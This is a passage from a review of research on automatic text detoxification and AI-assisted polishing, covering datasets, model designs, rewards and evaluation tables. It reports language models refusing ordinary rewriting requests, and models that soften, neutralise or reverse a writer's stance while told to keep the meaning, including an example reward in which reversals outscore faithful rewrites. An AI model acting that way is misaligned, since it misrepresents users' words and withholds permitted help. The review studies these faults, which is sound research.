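3. **Toxicity check.** Workers see only the rewrite and answer whether it contains offences or swear words.

Three to five people answered each question in the two checks, and the researchers kept only answers with an estimated confidence above 90%. They paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and paid for an answer of "I can't rewrite" only if another worker agreed. About 60% of the sentences got at least one accepted rewrite, at a total cost of $811.55.

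The meaning check would probably catch most reversals, because few people would say that "stupid comment" and "interesting comment" mean the same thing. It is less likely to catch softening, since the researchers give "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and "Do you realize that's wrong?" as an example of a matching pair.

Workers produced an accepted rewrite for only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences, compared with 71% for Reddit and 66% for Twitter. Common swear words accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences but only 3% of the edits to Jigsaw ones. On Reddit, a worker could often just delete a swear word, but in the Jigsaw comments the offence usually came from other words, which might also carry the writer's opinion.

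The dataset leaves out sentences that nobody could rewrite, such as "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise". It also leaves out sentences that workers considered inoffensive, such as "this idea seems to be a rather ignorant one". The training pairs therefore include few comments whose whole message is an insult and few examples of harsh criticism that a model should leave unchanged.

Logacheva and colleagues used the pairs to train BART, a Facebook language model, and compared it with older systems. Researchers in the field then judged rewrites of 200 test sentences, with three people judging each one.

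| System | Civil, by people | Content kept, by people | Automatic similarity | Civil, faithful and fluent, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on ParaDetox | 83.0% | 92.5% | 0.86 | 76% |
| BART, trained on 1,393 pairs from existing paraphrases | 75.0% | 70.5% | 0.81 | 50% |
| ParaGeDi | 93.0% | 41.5% | 0.71 | 37% |
| Deleting swear words | 78.5% | 44.5% | 0.93 | 21% |
| CondBERT | 93.5% | 25.0% | 0.77 | 15% |

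The ParaDetox model kept the content far more often than the systems trained without pairs, but most of that difference didn't show up in the automatic scores. CondBERT, for example, had the same automatic similarity score as the crowd workers' rewrites, 0.77, but people judged that it kept the content only a quarter of the time.

These results are good evidence that paired examples help preserve meaning, and the comparison between CAE-T5 and SED-T5 also supports this. The results don't show how often each system reversed a position, because "content not kept" also covers lost details and nonsense. The test sentences were also selected the same way as the training pairs, so they included only sentences that people could rewrite.

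### Changes of meaning inside the pairs

Human rewrites can change the meaning too. One ParaDetox pair turns "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" into "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty", which drops the criticism. Another turns a crude joke into "a bad joke", adding a judgment the original writer didn't make.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, say that the rewrites in public paired datasets often deviate from the original stance, but they did not count how often. Some of the example pairs in their own language model prompt have the same problem. In one, the writer accuses the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people. The rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people", which is still critical but makes a different accusation.

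Paired examples can also weaken the link between toxicity and negativity, because they include friendly swearing. An example from PAN's 2025 competition turns "he had steel balls too" into "he was brave too", and ParaDetox includes praise for a ham sandwich. A model can learn from such pairs that removing a swear word doesn't always require making the sentence more positive.

In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) added pairs in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese to the existing English, Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish ones. They used native speakers instead of crowd workers and had experts review the results. In every new language except Arabic, a single person worked on each sentence.

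The researchers limited the task to vulgar or profane language and excluded deep insults. Even so, annotators produced rewrites for only 31% of the German candidates and 33% of the Amharic ones. The share was 72% for Chinese, where they had first selected comments with few toxic words. Several languages had almost exactly 1,000 pairs, the number the project used, so annotators may have stopped once they had enough.

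Dementieva and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe both halves of each pair, including their tone and implied sentiment but not the writer's stance.

*LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, instead of crowd workers for all three ParaDetox steps and produced 8,276 pairs. This is cheaper, but if the model tends to soften criticism, it may also accept softened criticism when it checks the meaning.

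The 2025 competition allows a rough comparison between languages with and without training pairs. PAN supplied 400 pairs in each of nine languages and none in six others. When a language model judged the rewrites, the best system averaged 0.812 in the nine languages, just below the human rewrites at 0.820. In the other six, the best system scored 0.722 and the human rewrites 0.828. The lack of pairs may explain the larger gap, but the languages differ in other ways, and the judging model was trained on ratings collected for the previous year's competition. The task also excluded sarcasm, passive aggression and hateful comments with no neutral content to keep.

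### Changing only the offensive words

Local editing replaces the offensive words and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. CondBERT, the BERT-based local editor that Dale and colleagues built, finds the toxic words using weights from a classifier and can replace each one with more than one word.

Their other system, ParaGeDi, writes a new sentence instead. A paraphrasing model proposes candidates for each next word, and a smaller language model estimates how typical each candidate is of toxic and of civil text. ParaGeDi then favours the words more typical of civil text.

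Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, used language models both to find the offensive words and to replace them. MaRCo has three copies of BART. One is left unchanged, and the other two are trained on comments from Civil Comments, one on a million non-toxic comments and the other on 100,000 toxic ones.

To find offensive words, MaRCo hides each word in turn and asks the civil and toxic models what could go there. Each gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, P⁺ from the civil model and P⁻ from the toxic one. The disagreement at position i is

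d_i = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. MaRCo blanks out words whose d_i is high compared with the sentence's average.

It then writes the new sentence one word at a time, giving each candidate the score

z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the unchanged, civil and toxic models, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the last two. The unchanged model is given the full original sentence, so it tends to restore the original word. The other two are given the version with blanks. If their scores don't differ enough, the original word returns.

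The following invented scores, with α₁ and α₂ both set to 1, show how this could turn "stupid comment" into praise.

| Candidate | Unchanged model | Civil model | Toxic model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| "weak" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "interesting" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

"Weak" is civil, but it gains no points because it is equally common in toxic and civil comments. "Interesting" gains 2 points because it is more typical of civil ones. These scores are logarithms, so the unchanged model would have to assign "weak" more than seven times the probability of "interesting" for "weak" to score higher. Hallinan and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

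Logacheva and colleagues print several rewrites in which Dale and colleagues' two systems changed or lost the writer's opinion.

| Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | BART, trained on ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| "your types of examples are idiotic" | "very interesting" | "weird" | "not good" |
| Some countries' economies are "still shit" | "still exist today" | "still intact" | "still bad" |
| "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" | "not necessarily inflammatory" | "would be a bad thing" | "inappropriate" |
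| One party "gives a crap about humans after birth" | "gives a whole story about humans" | "doesn't believe in human life after birth" | "cares about humans" |

In the first example, CondBERT kept every word except "idiotic", but that was the only word that expressed the writer's opinion. Local editing preserves everything except the words it replaces, so it works well when a swear word only adds emphasis and badly when the insult expresses the opinion. The researchers chose these examples to show typical faults, so they don't indicate how common reversals are.

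Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three collections of subtle insults and hate speech. Human raters chose its rewrites as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. The raters could also flag bad grammar, but they weren't asked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The researchers used the similarity measure BERTScore for that.

CondBERT had the best BERTScore on all three collections, yet one of its printed rewrites clearly reverses the writer's position. The original writer hates living somewhere because there are "so many black people around". CondBERT's version includes "i could be living here" and "so many other nice people". MaRCo deleted only the word "black", so the writer still hates the place, but now because of crowding. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore can't separate the meaning a rewrite should keep from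 the toxic meaning it should remove.

### Rewarding similarity to the original

Yu and colleagues took 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, or 2,186, and discarded those whose sentences had a similarity below 0.5. They trained a language model on the remaining 2,011 pairs, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to produce those that earn higher rewards.

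For each toxic sentence, the model writes four candidates, and each candidate o for an original s receives the reward

R = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the candidate is civil, and Sim is the similarity of the two sentences' numerical representations. Yu and colleagues set λ to 5. Training then makes candidates more likely if their reward is above the average of the four. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

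They compared two versions, based on the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with other systems on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences. All the scores were computed automatically.

| Rewrites | Civil | Similarity to original | Fluent | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama | 95.98% | 82.39% | 88.38% | 69.61 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen | 93.74% | 83.93% | 87.33% | 68.26 |
| ParaDetox model | 90.31% | 85.77% | 88.97% | 67.83 |
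| Crowd workers | 95.53% | 77.33% | 88.23% | 65.36 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38% | 59.15% | 97.62% | 54.70 |

DetoxLLM was trained on pairs written by ChatGPT, which Yu and colleagues say tends to rewrite whole sentences. Sample outputs in *DetoxLLM* (2024) suggest that this kind of training can lead models to soften criticism. One model changed a complaint that government sucks the life out of an economy to "The actions of the government can negatively impact an economy."

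The Llama version was about as civil as DetoxLLM and stayed much closer to the originals. It made more sentences civil than the ParaDetox model did but scored about three points lower on similarity. It was less successful at making unfamiliar text civil. On DetoxLLM's own collection, the Llama version made 71% of comments civil, with a similarity of 83%, while DetoxLLM made 95% civil, with a similarity of 49%.

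The similarity scores don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that their system preserves meaning better than human annotators, because a rewrite also scores higher when it reuses the original's words. The crowd workers' rewrites had passed a human check of their meaning, yet they scored lower than those of every system in the table except DetoxLLM.

The paper's stated aim is to preserve "the original stance and intent", and its instructions ask the model to keep the writer's viewpoint. But the reward contains no measure of either. Take the earlier classifier that gave "weak comment" an 80% chance of being civil and "interesting comment" 98%. If their similarities to "stupid comment" are 0.75 and 0.70, the rewards are

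- 5 × 0.80 + 0.75 = 4.75 for the faithful rewrite
- 5 × 0.98 + 0.70 = 5.60 for the reversal

With these invented numbers, the reversal scores higher unless its similarity is at least 0.9 lower, which is very unlikely for a one-word change. The real classifier may be less biased, because it learned from ParaDetox, where the civil sentences usually keep the criticism in their toxic partners. Lowering λ would give similarity more weight. When Yu and colleagues reduced it from 5 to 1, similarity rose from 82.4% to 84.5% and the share of civil rewrites fell to 92.9%. A separate reward for keeping the stance would address the problem more directly, if a reliable stance checker were available.

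The filter barely changed similarity either. Without it, the Llama version scored 82.32% instead of 82.39%, although more of its rewrites were toxic or clumsy. A cut-off of 0.5 can remove pairs of unrelated sentences, but it would probably let reversals through.

### What readers prefer

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used a similar reward for whole arguments from online debates. "Inappropriate" here is broader than "toxic" and includes excessive emotion, unclear reasoning and a lack of openness to other people's arguments. The researchers had no paired examples, so they started with an instruction-following version of Llama and trained it with different balances between appropriateness and similarity.

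Native English speakers rated rewrites of 225 arguments on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was whether the rewrite "successfully preserves the intent and content of the original argument", which comes closer to measuring stance than a similarity score does. The raters also compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank the rewrites of each argument.

| Source of the rewrite | Appropriateness | Intent and content kept | Ranked best of six |
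|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 44.9% |
| More weight on appropriateness | 3.50 | 2.96 | 29.3% |
| People | 3.60 | 3.48 | 19.6% |
| No reward training | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.1% |
| Equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | 2.7% |
| More weight on similarity | 2.70 | 4.75 | 0.4% |

Readers most often preferred the version that kept the least of the original argument. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the arguments might disagree. A model trained on such preferences could learn to give up the writer's position to make the text more agreeable.

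Some raters commented that rewrites had flipped or neutralised the original stance. The researchers describe these cases as rare, but the comments were voluntary, so they don't give a reliable rate. Some of these rewrites changed a single word, such as "not" to "is", and others added counterarguments. The problem was most noticeable in short arguments, as it was with CAE-T5.

In one example, the writer opposes abortion and says that women who become pregnant through rape should give the child up for adoption. One rewrite says instead that "Every woman has the right to make this decision for herself". The link between toxicity and negativity doesn't explain this reversal well, because neither position is simply praise or criticism. The reward may instead have encouraged the model to concede the other side's point, which can raise its score if appropriateness includes openness to other views.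 The version with more weight on similarity mostly corrected the spelling and kept the writer's position.

### Small edits that add up

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) combines local edits with a reward. Its model suggests edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. The reward depends partly on how appropriate the whole argument becomes and partly on the share of edits that pass three tests. To pass, an edit must keep the sentence similar enough to the original, must not make it less fluent, and must resemble the way people usually edit.

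Raters gave these edits 4.41 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 3.13 for edits from the 2024 equal-weights model. Most of the improvement came from a newer language model, whose edits scored 4.29 before any reward training.

One round of editing made 42% of the arguments appropriate, according to a classifier. The researchers therefore fed the results back into the model until the share stopped rising, at about 66% after 11 rounds. Individual edits in the last round were almost as similar to the text they changed as those in the first, but the small changes accumulated, and the whole argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. When raters compared four versions of 100 arguments, they ranked the version after 11 rounds first for 82% of them.

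Letting the writer approve each edit protects against obvious reversals, such as "idiotic" becoming "very interesting". It protects less well against gradual drift, because each edit looks harmless next to the previous version. The writer would have to compare the final text with the original to notice the drift.

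## Do general-purpose language models still change what the writer meant?

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to make a comment less rude. The chatbot doesn't need separate collections of toxic and civil comments, because it learned to write from a very broad mix of text and then to follow instructions. So a link between toxicity and negativity in a dataset like Civil Comments can't distort its rewrites in the way it may have distorted CAE-T5's. The user can also tell the chatbot to keep the criticism.

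Chatbots may have a different bias, because developers usually train them further on people's judgements of their answers. If those people prefer polite answers, the model may learn to tone down any criticism or to refuse to rewrite offensive comments. Softening and refusal would then be more common than position reversal. To test this hypothesis, researchers would have to compare the same model's rewrites before and after that training, and no published study appears to have done so for softening.

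### Refusals

In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) tested whether two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, could rewrite toxic sentences as civil ones. The version trained to follow instructions refused the task altogether. A typical reply was that it could not detoxify a sentence with sexual content. The version without that training attempted the task, but a classifier accepted only 25% of its English rewrites as civil. The instruction training therefore probably caused the refusals, but it doesn't always have this effect. GPT-3.5 was also trained to follow instructions, and 99% of its English rewrites passed as civil.

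Models still differ in how often they refuse. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small open models only to polish messages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7.5% of the messages from a toxicity dataset, nearly all of them very hostile, while three models from Alibaba's Qwen family refused at most 0.1%. A refusal doesn't misrepresent the writer, but it leaves the most offensive comments unchanged.

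### Too polite or still toxic

In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure excessive politeness. In one of their examples, a customer complains angrily about a slow delivery. If a model makes the complaint too courteous, the customer service agent may not realise that the customer is upset.

The ToxiRewriteCN dataset has 1,556 toxic Chinese sentences and dialogues, each with a rewrite that removes the abuse but keeps the emotion. The researchers first filtered out hate speech and attacks on people's identity, which they considered unsuitable for rewriting. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then drafted rewrites of 5,132 remaining texts, and native speakers accepted or corrected the drafts. They also discarded 2,856 of these texts as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. The results therefore apply to fairly mild abuse, where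 the most common toxic word is the Chinese for "disgusting".

The researchers asked 17 models to rewrite the texts and used a classifier to sort the results by tone. "Neutral" here means the rewrite is neither abusive nor overly polite. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.25% | 67.16% | 14.59% |
| Qwen-Max | 24.94% | 64.46% | 10.60% |
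| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.89% | 57.84% | 21.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.59% | 61.95% | 7.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.44% | 58.55% | 5.01% |
| GPT-o1 | 38.50% | 56.75% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.03% | 43.44% | 21.53% |

GPT-4o had the highest share of neutral rewrites of all 17 models, but about a third of its rewrites still missed the intended tone. Models that produced fewer polite rewrites tended to leave more comments toxic. However, Llama 3 8B produced many polite rewrites and also left many comments toxic, so the results depend on how capable a model is as well as how cautiously it rewrites.

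A rewrite can be polite without reversing the writer's position. "Could you please find out why my parcel is late?" is still a complaint, whereas "Thank you for the quick delivery" reverses the customer's meaning. The classifier could label both as polite. It could also label a rewrite that reverses the writer's position as neutral. DeepSeek-R1's 21.27% could therefore be higher or lower than its actual reversal rate.

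Wang and colleagues also showed annotators 100 pairs of rewrites, one neutral and one polite, and asked which better preserved the writer's intent. The annotators chose the neutral one in 79 cases. In the study of debate arguments by Ziegenbein and colleagues, readers most often preferred the rewrites that kept the least of the original. The two studies gave different instructions, which may explain the different results.

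### Newer models and Arabic posts

All 17 models are old by the standards of late 2026. *AraDetox* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructing both to keep each writer's stance, target and sentiment. Three native speakers judged 2,400 rewrites and found that 86% to 93% kept the original meaning, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic.

Those rates probably make the models look better than they are, because the dataset's developer had regenerated refusals and rewrites that changed the meaning substantially. The judges' yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish reversed meanings from lost details. About 24% of GPT-5's dialect rewrites added something that wasn't in the original, compared with 12% to 18% of Gemini's rewrites.

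Sentiment classifiers rated 49% to 54% of GPT-5's rewrites as negative in Modern Standard Arabic, the more formal variety, compared with 66% to 74% in dialect. The instructions about stance and sentiment were the same for both. Asking for formal language may therefore soften a rewrite by itself, although the classifiers may also rate formal Arabic as less negative than it is.

### What polishing removes

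Many people ask a writing assistant for a better message without mentioning toxicity. Chen and Chen used the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Their toxic messages came from Civil Comments, and a trained classifier played the part of the reader. They measured how well the classifier's toxicity scores matched the human ratings of the originals, before and after polishing:

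retention = correlation after polishing / correlation before polishing

For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. The researchers did a similar calculation for sentiment, using a separate set of tweets. As a control, they translated messages into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it.

| Rewritten by | Share of text changed | Toxicity signal kept | Sentiment signal kept |
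|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 99% |

Detoxification is meant to remove signs of toxicity, so the sentiment figures are more informative about whether the meaning changed. After Llama rewrote the tweets, the classifier could still tell positive, neutral and negative ones apart as well as before, which it couldn't have done if Llama had routinely turned criticism into praise. But these were ordinary tweets, and few would have resembled "stupid comment", so the result is little evidence of how Llama would handle the short insults that CAE-T5 reversed.

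In the translation control, rewording a message did little to hide its hostility, so the larger loss under Llama probably came from the request to polish or from what the model had learned about good writing. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

Polishing can also remove part of the message. Llama rewrote "some drunk moron will start another one soon" as "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but drops the blame. Chen and Chen retrained their classifier on polished text to see whether a reader could learn to detect the original hostility. The retrained classifier recovered only 39% of the lost signal. Mild and furious writers often ended up with nearly the same text. When the researchers asked for the exact tone to be kept, one model still changed it, and another kept it by changing almost nothing.

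A study of emotion, *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026), found much larger changes, but its design makes them hard to interpret. Microsoft's Phi-3 rewrote about 30,000 toxic comments and social media posts in four styles modelled on the Windows Notepad assistant. A classifier assigned a different emotion to 57% to 76% of the rewrites, depending on the dataset and style. In the hate-speech dataset, the inspirational style changed about 79% of angry posts to happy ones, compared with only 14% for the formal style.

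An inspirational rewrite is supposed to sound uplifting, so a change from anger to happiness may just mean that the model followed the request. The classifier also had to choose one of six emotions even for neutral text, and its "happiness" category included approval and desire. Hasan and colleagues did not measure stance, and none of the four styles called for removing toxicity, so their figures can't show how often detoxification changes a writer's position.

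### Shifts in stance

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured opinions more directly. They asked nine models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to improve tweets on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The tweets came from the collection that Mohammad and colleagues used. Classifiers scored each tweet from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical tweets from each side.

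The models tended to push tweets on a given topic in the same direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved tweets towards support on every topic except atheism. The main analysis left out rewrites that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original, because a user would be unlikely to post them. It therefore measures how much the strength of an opinion changed rather than how often opinions reversed. The pattern was similar when the researchers included the reversed tweets.

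The models' own bias seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. Atheism doesn't fit this explanation, because the models' output was favourable to it but their rewrites shifted tweets against it. The rewrites may have made the language more positive, and positive tweets about atheism in this collection probably tended to oppose it. This explanation is a guess, but it would be a new form of the confusion between sentiment and stance.

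*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate positions became stronger rather than softer. The study gave a model a claim, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that position, and a second copy of the model tried to identify the position from the argument. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the second copy put about 2% of the non-neutral positions on the wrong side, but it identified about 82% of the moderate ones as strong.

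Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether the use of AI should be abandoned. They recognised the mild disagreement that the second copy had read as strong, so the exaggeration came from that copy's reading. But when GPT-5.4 was told to agree mildly that AI should be abandoned, most readers thought that all 20 of its arguments disagreed. A recent model can therefore still reverse a position it has been told to express. However, these arguments covered only one topic, and the model was writing from scratch rather than rewriting an existing text.

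The closest test of everyday editing used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the essays using feedback from a human expert. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Its version still concluded that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, but the reason it gave now supported them.

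The student's sentence wasn't rude, so a need for politeness doesn't explain this reversal. Abdulhai and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it can't show how common such changes are. In general revisions, the models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, making the essays more emotional overall, not just more cheerful.

### Whether writers notice

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays by heavy users of the model were neutral 69% more often than essays by people without access to it. This comparison doesn't prove that the model made the essays neutral, because participants chose how much to use it, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

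The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who had written without help. Some writers evidently notice that a text no longer sounds like them and accept it anyway. They may be less likely to notice a changed opinion, especially if the new text is fluent and only one word is wrong.

Readers can also notice a difference in voice. Bose, Perera and Dorr (2023), in *Detoxifying Online Discourse*, trained a model to rewrite Reddit posts about abortion. When they guided it with ChatGPT's rephrasings, annotators rated the results more constructive (3.32 out of 5, up from 2.54) but less authentic (3.39, down from 3.68). In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT itself changed "horribly sexist" to "discriminatory towards women", which is more formal but keeps the criticism.

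### Suggestions in political conversations

The best evidence on how rewriting affects a discussion comes from an experiment in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). It put 1,574 people into online chats, each with a partner who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested rephrasings of one person's messages. It offered three versions each time: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

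People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The benefits went mainly to their partners. After at least one suggestion, partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. Their willingness to respect political opponents was about 2.5 points higher, and roughly 6 points higher after four suggestions. The people who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect opponents, but they didn't find the conversation better.

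The suggestions produced no extra change in participants' views on guns. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

The experiment doesn't show that the rewrites kept each writer's position. The researchers checked that the mix of topics stayed the same, but a message supporting background checks has the same topic as one opposing them. Writers may also have accepted suggestions without reading them closely. The model offered suggestions at regular intervals whether or not a message was rude, so many of the originals may not have needed detoxifying.

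### Unequal and accumulating effects

Polishing messages with a language model can change which writers a moderator notices. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who looks for the most hostile tenth of writers when half of all writers polish their messages with Llama. The moderator found 73% of the hostile writers who hadn't used the model but only 6% of those who had. A hostile person could use this to avoid detection.

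The changes may also vary with the writer's culture. Chen and Chen cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, in which suggestions from a Western-centric model pulled Indian writers towards a Western style. Neither study measured whether some groups have their opinions reversed more often than others.

Small shifts could add up when many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed this mathematically, assuming that people repeatedly average their own original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts. If everyone uses the model, is equally stubborn, and influences others as much as others influence them, then

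final shift in average opinion = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

B is the average shift from editing everyone's posts once. The stubbornness λ is the weight people give to their original opinion. In an edited post, the writer's opinion has weight m, and the model's neutral point has the rest. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the final shift is (0.7 / 0.37)B, or about 1.9B. The shift grows because people respond to edited posts, and the model then edits their responses too.

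In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users adopted the model, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Real people may not form opinions the way the simulations assume, so the result is a reason to take small biases seriously rather than a forecast.

### Suggesting a rewrite or imposing one

Hasan and colleagues propose automatic rewriting, in which a filter finds harmful comments, a model softens them, and other users see only the softened versions. This could protect readers from people who intend to hurt them and would reject any suggested rewording.

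The main objection to rewriting comments automatically is that a site would publish words its users never agreed to. If it rewrote 10,000 comments a day and reversed the meaning of 1% of them, 100 comments a day would say the opposite of what their writers meant, and some of those writers might never find out. *AraDetox* warns that automatic detoxification could also weaken legitimate political speech or remove evidence of abuse, and recommends human oversight.

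Automatic rewriting would also give platforms a way to influence opinion through their instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a related feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. Using X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, they found that Grok supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. Most of this gap came from one guideline, an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

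Suggesting a rewrite that the author can reject is safer, because the author knows what the comment meant and automatic stance checks are still unreliable. But authors have to compare the two versions carefully, and a site could make this easier by showing them side by side with the changed words highlighted. If the author rejects every suggestion, the site can still remove an abusive comment, which hides the author's opinion without attributing the opposite one to them.
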